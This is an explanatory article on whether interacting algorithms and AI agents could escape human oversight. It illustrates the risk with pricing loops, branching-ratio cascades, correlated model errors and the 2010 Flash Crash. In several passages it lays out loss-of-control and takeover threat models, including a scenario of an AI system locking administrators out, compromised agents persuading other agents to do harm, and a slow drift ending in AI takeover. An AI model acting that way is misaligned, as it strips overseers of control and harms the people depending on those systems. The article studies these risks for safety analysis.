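# Could Interacting Algorithms Escape Human Oversight? The Arguments For and Against Catastrophe

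## What is the claim that interacting algorithms could end in catastrophe?

Interaction risk is the possibility that many automated systems, each doing roughly what its owner asked, will together cause a harm that none would have caused alone. On a small scale, this happens when navigation apps send many drivers down the same side street and cause a jam. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious damage, think the same mechanism could cause far greater harm, even if no system is faulty or hostile. They believe software that trades, sets prices, writes code and manages staff could start changes that reinforce themselves, happen too fast for the people in charge to control and become too hard to undo. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction and a world in which people survive but no longer have any say in its future.

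*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of advanced AI systems were still fairly rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes wider use, with organisations deploying AI rapidly and one company's software increasingly interacting with that of its suppliers and customers.

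### The basic terms

An optimiser is a system that selects actions to raise some measured objective, such as profit, clicks or task completion. A satnav that picks the quickest route is an optimiser, and so is a hotel chain that raises its room rates for a concert. The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction. A program that searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays is an AI agent, but a chatbot that only suggests a holiday is not. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear.

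Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and change or stop it in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop with three functions: sensing, deciding and intervening. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal needs all three, because the pedal is useless if the instructor isn't watching the road. Oversight also fails if the instructor brakes too late.

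An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that arises from how systems respond to one another and that no system would produce alone. Hammond and colleagues use the simple example of which side of the road to drive on. Driving is safe when everyone keeps to the same side, whether left or right, but it is deadly when half the cars keep to each side, even though a mechanic who inspected any one of those cars would find nothing wrong with it.

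Whether such a failure dies away or grows depends on feedback. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. Negative feedback shrinks the first change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because a room is too warm. Positive feedback enlarges the first change, whether the result is good or bad. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the classic example of a bank run. Customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and frightens more customers into withdrawing theirs, until a bank that was sound fails.

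Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to institutions as well as to AI models. In this sense, the coffee trade is fairly well aligned with coffee drinkers, because it gets them their coffee even though the many people working in it mostly want to earn a living. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close is poorly aligned with its callers.

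Finally, lock-in is a state that has become too difficult, or impossible, to reverse. Once a country has built its junctions, signs and cars for one side of the road, hardly anyone proposes switching. Switching is difficult but possible, and Sweden did it in 1967.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Systems that each meet their own objective can jointly produce an outcome that nobody chose.
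2. Some of these interactions amplify themselves.
3. Human oversight weakens as the systems grow in number and speed.
4. The change becomes costly or impossible to reverse.
5. The result reaches catastrophic scale.

A thought experiment by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander shows how the steps depend on one another. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, he imagined one automated company that buys steel and sells mining robots, and another that buys mining robots and sells steel. More robots yield more steel, and more steel makes more robots, so the pair could keep expanding even if no human wanted either product. This covers steps 1 and 2, but the loop is not yet dangerous, because inspectors can see what the two plants are doing and cut off their electricity. It becomes dangerous if the trades are too fast or obscure for anyone to follow, if so much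 else relies on the companies that closing them would do more harm than leaving them open, and if they consume significant amounts of something people need. Alexander doubted that such a loop would even start, since companies are created to serve human customers, directly or through other companies. He thought one would normally form only by accident, but guessed that one would be enough.

The argument needs all five steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. If trading programs drive a market down and it recovers by the afternoon, the episode is good evidence for steps 1 and 2 but, if anything, evidence against step 4. If, for illustration, each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 59 per cent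 of the time. At 50 per cent a step, it would hold about 3 per cent of the time. These figures are for a single route, and an economy full of optimisers has many, so the overall chance of catastrophe could be higher.

An objector therefore has to refute only one step, and each objection targets particular steps. For example, someone who points to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges is disputing step 3 or step 4 and can still accept step 1.

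The steps are not equally well supported. The Australian Department of Industry takes as its premise step 1, that a system of safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable itself. It adds that none of the failures it discusses is entirely new, but that they now happen faster and leave people fewer chances to catch them. This is close to step 3. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, put that step more bluntly: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." He explained that a chatbot waits for its user, whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days.

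Step 4 relies more on reasoning. In an interview with the AXRP podcast (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they will have no alternative to the system and it could stop them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the system has already become that powerful, and the dispute is largely about whether people would let that happen.

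### Where the idea came from

The argument developed over about forty years. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so intricate and tightly coupled that accidents are normal in them. Alexander extended the worry to whole economies, calling one that runs without human participation an "ascended economy", though the post ends by predicting that a superintelligent machine would emerge from a laboratory first. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better and better at getting what it can measure, in contrast to the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. (Christiano's own median expectation, given in the comments, was that people would avoid catastrophe.) Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic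 Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) told stories of extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. Critch's term "robust agent-agnostic process" means a process, such as competitive pressure, that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. Two works from early 2025 gave the idea its present form: Kulveit and colleagues described a gradual loss of human influence in the economy, culture and the state, and Hammond and colleagues catalogued ways groups of AI agents can fail.

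### How it differs from a hostile takeover and from misuse

Most discussion of extreme AI risk has concerned scenarios other than gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues single out two: an autonomous system with its own goals abruptly tries to seize power, or people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Both have a culprit and usually a decisive moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved and no single agent causing one defining event.

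This changes which precautions help. A developer can test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, but a test of one agent would miss some hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists some multi-agent hazards that are absent when agents operate individually. Making every agent loyal to its user is not enough either. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests can still end up in conflict. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can also disrupt human control without acquiring any, much as fog can take away a captain's control of a ship.

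The slow scenario unfolds differently from a more familiar AI takeover, but the two may end the same way. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers were concluding that the slow scenario involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that the end state had been miscommunicated, and expected a more familiar AI takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year. On this view, the slow part mattered because it was the last period in which anyone could have intervened.

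### How bad counts as catastrophic

Step 5 needs a scale, and *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* provides one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI and kept the 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate. They grade such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

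| Grade | What it covers | Example | Share of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | An agent whose user asked it only to find the cheapest option goes ahead and buys it | None |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl; recovery is slow | 8 |
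| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction | 4 |

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues based this threshold on a 2011 US assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted the figure for inflation. This is a low threshold for a "catastrophe". Damage in the 12 scenarios ranges from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and step 5 concerns the upper part of that range.

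The scheme has two weaknesses when applied to the interaction argument. Stix and colleagues could not estimate a separate cost for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both measures, and in practice the graph has one dimension. They also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although the gradual accounts mostly describe that outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment as one of three extreme endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse of civilisation, and note that it is compatible with material prosperity. In one version that Kulveit and colleagues consider, the economy grows throughout while people lose their influence over it. A scale in dollars of damage would not capture that loss. Judged by permanence, though, such an outcome belongs in the strict grade, and it fits the usual definition of an existential catastrophe,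 which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### The kinds of interaction failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when drivers follow different rules of the road. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, including overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that more capable systems may make conflict and collusion worse.

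Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections greatly alters the behaviour of the group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and unpredictability;
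- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises and so lose mutual gains;
- emergent agency, where a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of attack that exist only because there are many agents.

Network effects and destabilising dynamics matter most for step 2. Selection pressures matter for step 3, since Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act alone to have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a human. The catalogue has much less on steps 4 and 5, because its compilers deliberately chose examples of modest size. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the catalogue, wrote in the accompanying announcement, *New Report* (2025), that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

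The two main objections accept much of this argument but deny that it ends in catastrophe. The first is that a gradual failure would give people time to notice the trouble and turn back before step 4 took hold. Alexander partly conceded this when remarking of the ascended economy that "at least here we could see it coming". The second, made by Jedlička, is that the gradual scenarios include only positive feedback and leave out the conflict, political mobilisation and changes of mind through which societies push back, so the loops of step 2 would meet resistance well before step 5.

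## How can systems that each work as intended go wrong together?

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument do not depend on advanced technology. There are already good examples from commuting and bookselling, and school algebra is enough to follow them. The failures come in three patterns. In a bad equilibrium, everyone settles into an arrangement that leaves them all worse off, and no one can improve it by acting alone. In a runaway loop, positive feedback between the systems makes a problem grow. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, a data source or a supplier. The patterns differ in how bad they can get and in what stops them.

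### A bad equilibrium: the road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen every journey. In the standard example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every journey takes 65 minutes.

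The council then builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first driver to try this arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, congestion makes each narrow road take 40 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 80.

No driver has a reason to stop using the link. A driver who alone avoids it has to swap a 40-minute narrow road for a 45-minute wide one, and arrives after 85 minutes instead of 80. If everyone avoided the link, they would each save 15 minutes. Better satnavs would not help, because the link is already each driver's fastest route. The delay builds up because drivers don't account for the small amount of time each of them adds to the other 3,999 journeys. Something similar seems to happen in real cities. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway,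 and congestion in Manhattan eased when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990.

This is step 1 without step 2. The journey takes 80 minutes today and will take 80 minutes next year, because the incentives that keep drivers on these routes also keep the delay steady. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, it has been proven that drivers who each pick their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan. This limit doesn't hold if delays can rise more steeply, so it doesn't apply to selfish choices in general.

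### A runaway loop: the $23.7 million book

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the new copies offered by two sellers cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described watching the two sellers' prices for days until the pattern was clear.

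Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. Both rules make commercial sense, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) each day.

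A price that rises 27 per cent a round doubles about every three rounds. This one peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, about 11 rounds after the first price Eisen recorded. Nobody recorded the starting price, but a climb from $35, roughly the price of a used copy, would have taken some 56 rounds, or eight weeks at one round a day.

The figure of 1.268 is the loop gain, the factor by which a change is multiplied each time it goes round a feedback loop. A change grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The gain depends on both sellers' rules, and neither rule is dangerous in itself, so testing either program alone would have missed the problem. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 per cent, the gain would have been about 0.95 and the price would have fallen. The price would also have drifted down if bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27.

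Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, use the case to introduce what they call algorithmic collisions: interaction failures between automated systems that often run without any awareness of each other, and whose owners may not know what else is operating nearby. They also calculate what would have happened if the two programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day. A $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds and the annual output of the United States in under twelve. (They give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, which hardly affects the result.)

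### From two sellers to a crowd

When thousands of systems interact, there is rarely a single loop to trace. One program's action sets off several others, and each of those may set off more, as when automated trades provoked more automated trades in the Flash Crash of 2010. A useful measure of this is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

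Suppose something outside the system causes one event, which triggers n others on average. Those trigger n² more, and so on. Counting the first event, the average total is 1 + n + n² + n³ + ..., which equals 1/(1−n) if n is below 1. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) leaves out the first event, which gives n/(1−n), and notes that n is also the share of all events that other events caused. In a market where n is 0.9, nine price changes in ten are reactions to earlier price changes. Filimonov and Sornette tried to measure this share in the United States in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012).

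When the branching ratio is above 1, the sum has no finite value, and the outcome depends on how many systems there are to infect. Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board calculate this outcome for a fleet of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). In their model, the branching ratio is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a fault crosses a link. The table uses the formula for ratios below 1 and their results for ratios above 1.

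| Branching ratio | What one trigger leads to |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 events on average |
| 0.9 | 10 events on average |
| 0.99 | 100 events on average |
| 1.2 | A 31% chance of an outbreak that reaches 31% of the fleet |
| 1.6 | A 64% chance of an outbreak that reaches 64% of the fleet |
| 2 | An 80% chance of an outbreak that reaches 80% of the fleet |

(The two percentages in each row match because a large outbreak fills one connected part of the network, and a fault that starts at random lands in that part as often as its size suggests.)

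The danger is easy to underestimate when n is well below the threshold. A rise in n from 0.5 to 0.59 takes the average cascade from 2 events to about 2.4, which an operator might never notice. The same rise from 0.9 to 0.99 takes it from 10 to 100. Near the threshold, averages also hide wide variation. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models discussions among AI agents as cascades of claims, finds that cascade sizes vary most when the ratio is close to 1. Many triggers lead to little and a few lead to very large cascades, so a long period without a large cascade is weak evidence that a system is safe.

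Nagaraj and Lee add that agents that can read and write can spread faults by persuasion as well as through technical links, such as shared passwords. A compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful and give a plausible reason. Suppose the technical links have a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion has one of 0.4. An auditor who checked either channel alone would pass it, but the combined ratio is 1.2, and a large outbreak is possible once the ratio exceeds 1. This assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm can then spread the fault through both channels. If it can spread the fault only by persuasion, the overall ratio is the larger of the two, 0.8, which is too low for a large outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents sharing a workspace can usually spread faults through both channels, but they offer no data on this.

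### Many possible pairs, few that matter

A common argument for alarm is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. N systems form N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 systems form 190 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs that someone would have to check. Chiodo and Müller find grounds for hope in the same arithmetic, because if regulators could deal with 70 per cent of systems, the remaining 30 per cent would form only about 9 per cent of the original pairs.

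Both versions treat every pair of agents as equally important, but most pairs never interact. If each of 1,000 agents deals with four others, only 2,000 of the 499,500 possible links exist. The branching ratio depends on the number of links per agent and the chance that a fault crosses each one. With four links per agent, it passes 1 when that chance exceeds a quarter, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Giving each agent more links would raise the ratio.

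The arrangement of links between AI agents can matter more than their number. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread among cooperating agents. In the model, an error takes hold if the chance of passing it along a link, multiplied by a score for the network's connectivity, exceeds the chance that an agent corrects it. The score, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, is 2 for 100 agents in a ring and 10 for one central agent linked to 100 others, although both networks have 100 links. Suppose that in each step an error has a 5 per cent chance of crossing a link and a 30 per cent chance of being corrected. The error dies out in the ring, where 0.05 × 2 is 0.1, which is less than 0.3, but spreads around the hub, where 0.05 × 10 is 0.5. The paper's experiments fit this pattern, with errors filling hub-based networks faster than decentralised ones.

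A few well-placed barriers can therefore greatly limit how far an outbreak spreads. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak at a branching ratio of 2 reaches 80 per cent of an undivided fleet, but only 20 per cent if the operator has divided the fleet into four sealed groups, and 5 per cent with sixteen. This protects against an accident that begins in one group, but an attacker who starts an outbreak in every group still reaches 80 per cent of the fleet.

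### Common-cause failure: when numbers stop helping

Suppose a bank has three people check every large payment, and each of them misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given fraud one time in a thousand. Now suppose the bank replaces them with three copies of one AI model that also misses one fraud in ten. If the copies all miss the same frauds, the bank misses one fraud in ten, and the second and third copies add nothing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that this is hard to spot because three matching wrong answers look the same as successful confirmation.

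This is not strictly an interaction failure, because the copies need not respond to one another, but the boundary is blurred. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances and look for the time of lowest demand to run them. Choosing 2 a.m. would work if only one company did it, but they all do, so the devices come on together and the surge threatens the grid.

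Nagaraj and Lee show how much protection a large fleet loses when its agents share a model. In their example, each agent has small losses of its own that average 0.15 units. In 3 per cent of periods, a shared fault, such as a bad update to the model, adds 1 unit to every agent's loss, which raises the overall average to 0.18. Financial supervisors worry more about bad periods than average ones, so the example uses the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of periods. In a large fleet, the individual losses even out at about 0.15 per agent, and the shared fault makes a period bad. The fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst periods, so the average loss per agent in those periods is 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding agents cannot bring this average below 0.75, although it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew if there were no shared fault.

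These inputs are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate them to any real market. Even with different inputs, adding agents dilutes independent faults but not a shared one. It helps to limit how many agents a fault can reach at once. An operator who gives the update to a tenth of the fleet first, and catches the fault there, cuts the 0.75 to 0.21.

The same work describes a case in which the usual advice to buy different models fails. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, their losses rise and fall together even though they share no model. In the worked example, agents pass on 10 per cent of their peers' average behaviour in calm periods and 60 per cent under stress. The average loss is then 0.29 in the worst periods, compared with 0.17 overall. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in copying under stress a conjecture and say that no experiment has tested it.

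Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Some of that difference is appropriate, because an applicant who doesn't suit the job should be rejected everywhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern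 in forecasts. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match.

There is a serious challenge to these figures. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data and allowed for the fact that some questions are harder than others. Most of the excess similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this correction can hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation vanished, because the method counted every shared blind spot as a hard question. It came back as they added more varied models. They conclude that the data cannot yet settle which explanation is right. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper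 and the one by Kim and colleagues.)

The dispute is more about why models fail together than whether they do. A bank that checks one model's answers with a second gains little if both fail on the difficult cases, whatever the reason. But the reason does affect how to fix the problem. Buying from more varied suppliers should help if shared training causes the shared mistakes, but it won't if the questions are hard for every current model.

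### Perrow's two conditions

Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly, with little time or spare stock to absorb a mistake. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to fix a timetabling error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators know what to watch.

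Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was ordinary, but the operators had only minutes to work out how the faults combined, which took investigators much longer. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

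Networks of AI agents can be both complex and tightly coupled. Owners face complexity when they cannot see what other systems are running nearby. Coupling tightens when each agent acts immediately on the previous one's output. A human colleague may pause to query an odd figure, which gives the system some slack. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by the Gradient Institute, finds that an agent built on a language model typically accepts a flawed input and continues from it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, uses the example of a smart electricity grid with agents at the household, national and cross-border levels. Help Net Security's summary of that study, *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, lists strong coupling as a recurring pattern of risk, along with groups of agents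 that reinforce one another's limited information.

Perrow's theory gives no unit for measuring complexity or coupling, so it is easy to decide after an accident that the system was too complex. The branching ratio avoids this weakness. Perrow's theory is useful for deciding where to look for risks, but it is a poor guide to how likely an accident is.

### Why most loops stop

Positive feedback is common but catastrophes are rare, so something usually stops the feedback, often saturation. At a branching ratio of 2, each affected agent at first passes a fault to two others. Once half the agents have the fault, half of those links lead to agents that already have it, so the effective ratio falls to 1, and after that each round of new faults is smaller than the last. Budgets also impose a limit, because a program that keeps buying eventually runs out of money. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual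 Elites?* includes such limits in its model of agent discussions, where the number of agents, the amount of text each can handle, their capacity to communicate and the depth of the task all cap the size of a cascade.

Loops also stop because somebody notices them. Chiodo and Müller describe a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on it. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until another guest explained the two customs to them. The book spiral ended in much the same way. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 four days later, which suggests that whoever stepped in had at first corrected only the price, not the rules behind it. By 26 April, according to The Register's *Amazon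 algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out. A loop between two parties ends when either one stops, so it is easier to fix than Braess's traffic jam, where a single driver who avoids the link changes almost nothing.

The objection is right that a loop gain above 1 does not by itself imply a catastrophe. But a limit guarantees only that growth will end, and it may end too late. A bank run stops when the bank has no money left, and the outbreak at a branching ratio of 2 stops after reaching four-fifths of the fleet. The book spiral was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, and at one round a day a person had plenty of time to step in. At ten rounds a second, nobody would have had time, and the sellers would have needed an automatic limit. A maximum price of $500 would have stopped the spiral at either speed, but as Eisen noted, neither program had a built-in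 check on the prices it produced.

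## What has happened when deployed algorithms interacted?

In financial markets, loops like the booksellers' run in minutes and people lose money. Exchanges also record the time of every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. Much of the best evidence on interaction failures therefore comes from finance. The best-documented slow case is petrol pricing in Germany.

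| Case | What interacted | Speed | Damage | What stopped it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | A fund's selling program and other firms' trading programs | A fall of over 5% in under five minutes | Over 20,000 trades at wildly wrong prices | A five-second trading pause | Under half an hour for most prices |
| Crypto cascade, October 2025 | Exchanges' automatic selling of indebted traders' positions | Billions of dollars of forced sales within an hour | $19 billion of positions closed | Exchanges' emergency measures, and a shortage of positions left to close | Partial within three days |
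| German petrol, from 2017 | Neighbouring stations' pricing software | Gradual | Profit margins up 28% where both of two local rivals adopted it | Nothing known | None known |

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors in American markets were already nervous that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had fallen by more than half since the morning. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes a later report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to that summary, a mutual fund company started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The press widely named the seller as Waddell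 & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on a calm day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same fund had made a sale of this size before, it used a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

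Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold anything for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2.41, sold about 2,000 of them. In the process they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, often passing the same ones back and forth. The fund's program treated this activity as a sign of a busy market and sold faster.

Such a rule can generate more of its own selling. If each contract the fund sold led to about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, the fund would then sell 9 per cent of that volume, or about one more contract. The loop gain would be about 1, so the selling could sustain itself with no other activity in the market. This is only an illustration of the mechanism, because real volume had many other sources.

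The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy dropped below 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied and began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its explanation. The fund's sales also support it, because its program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after, while the price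 was rising. The big sale alone was therefore not enough to make the market collapse.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many of them stopped at once, few buyers were left. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that were never meant to be used, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. The market-wide trading halts in place at the time were never triggered.

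Most share prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The Dow Jones index, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 down. The exchanges cancelled all trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, more than 20,000 in total. Trades at smaller price changes stood, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. Bart Zhou Yueshen, a finance researcher who studied the fund's trades with Albert Menkveld, estimated in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the fund gave up between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling when it did.

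### Did the fast traders cause it?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, using records that identified each account. They found that high-frequency traders responded to falling prices during the crash much as they had earlier in the week. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought while prices fell. On this evidence, high-frequency traders did not start the crash.

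The fast traders did make the crash worse. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts into a falling market, and the price dropped further. Traditional market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, kept what they had bought until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that fast traders were quick to take the last good offers. On the earlier days, they made about 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepts a buyer's standing offer, but 55 per cent of those made just before the price moved down. Behaviour that had been harmless on 5 May helped to produce a crash on 6 May. That fits the definition of an interaction failure very well, though the finding that the fast traders behaved normally is sometimes read as clearing them.

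Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it tracks, traders buy it and sell the shares, which spreads a large sale across many buyers. They found that these links broke just before the crash, so the fund had to sell to a much smaller group. At the worst point, the E-mini was more than 1 per cent cheaper than an equivalent fund. A passage from Menkveld's research, quoted by the trading firm Themis Trading, suggests that no single agent was responsible and that the crash was "the product of agent interaction".

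Yueshen still says that nobody understands the true cause, and lists a large sale, a technical glitch and one fraudulent trader as possible causes. That uncertainty matters more for assigning blame than for steps 1 and 2, because even if a fraudster or a glitch started the fall, the later fall depended on how other programs responded.

### Knight Capital: one firm's broken software

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This was a different kind of accident from the Flash Crash, though people often mention the two together. The SEC found that Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent out its orders. When staff installed new code incorrectly, some orders activated the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent over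 4 million orders to the market, and it ended up with several billion dollars of shares it didn't want.

Other firms' programs traded with Knight, but the fault did not depend on how they responded. A competent test of Knight's software alone should have revealed it. The Flash Crash was different, because no test of the fund's selling program alone would have revealed the problem. Most remedies for Knight's fault are therefore ordinary, such as better testing and a limit on the number of orders.

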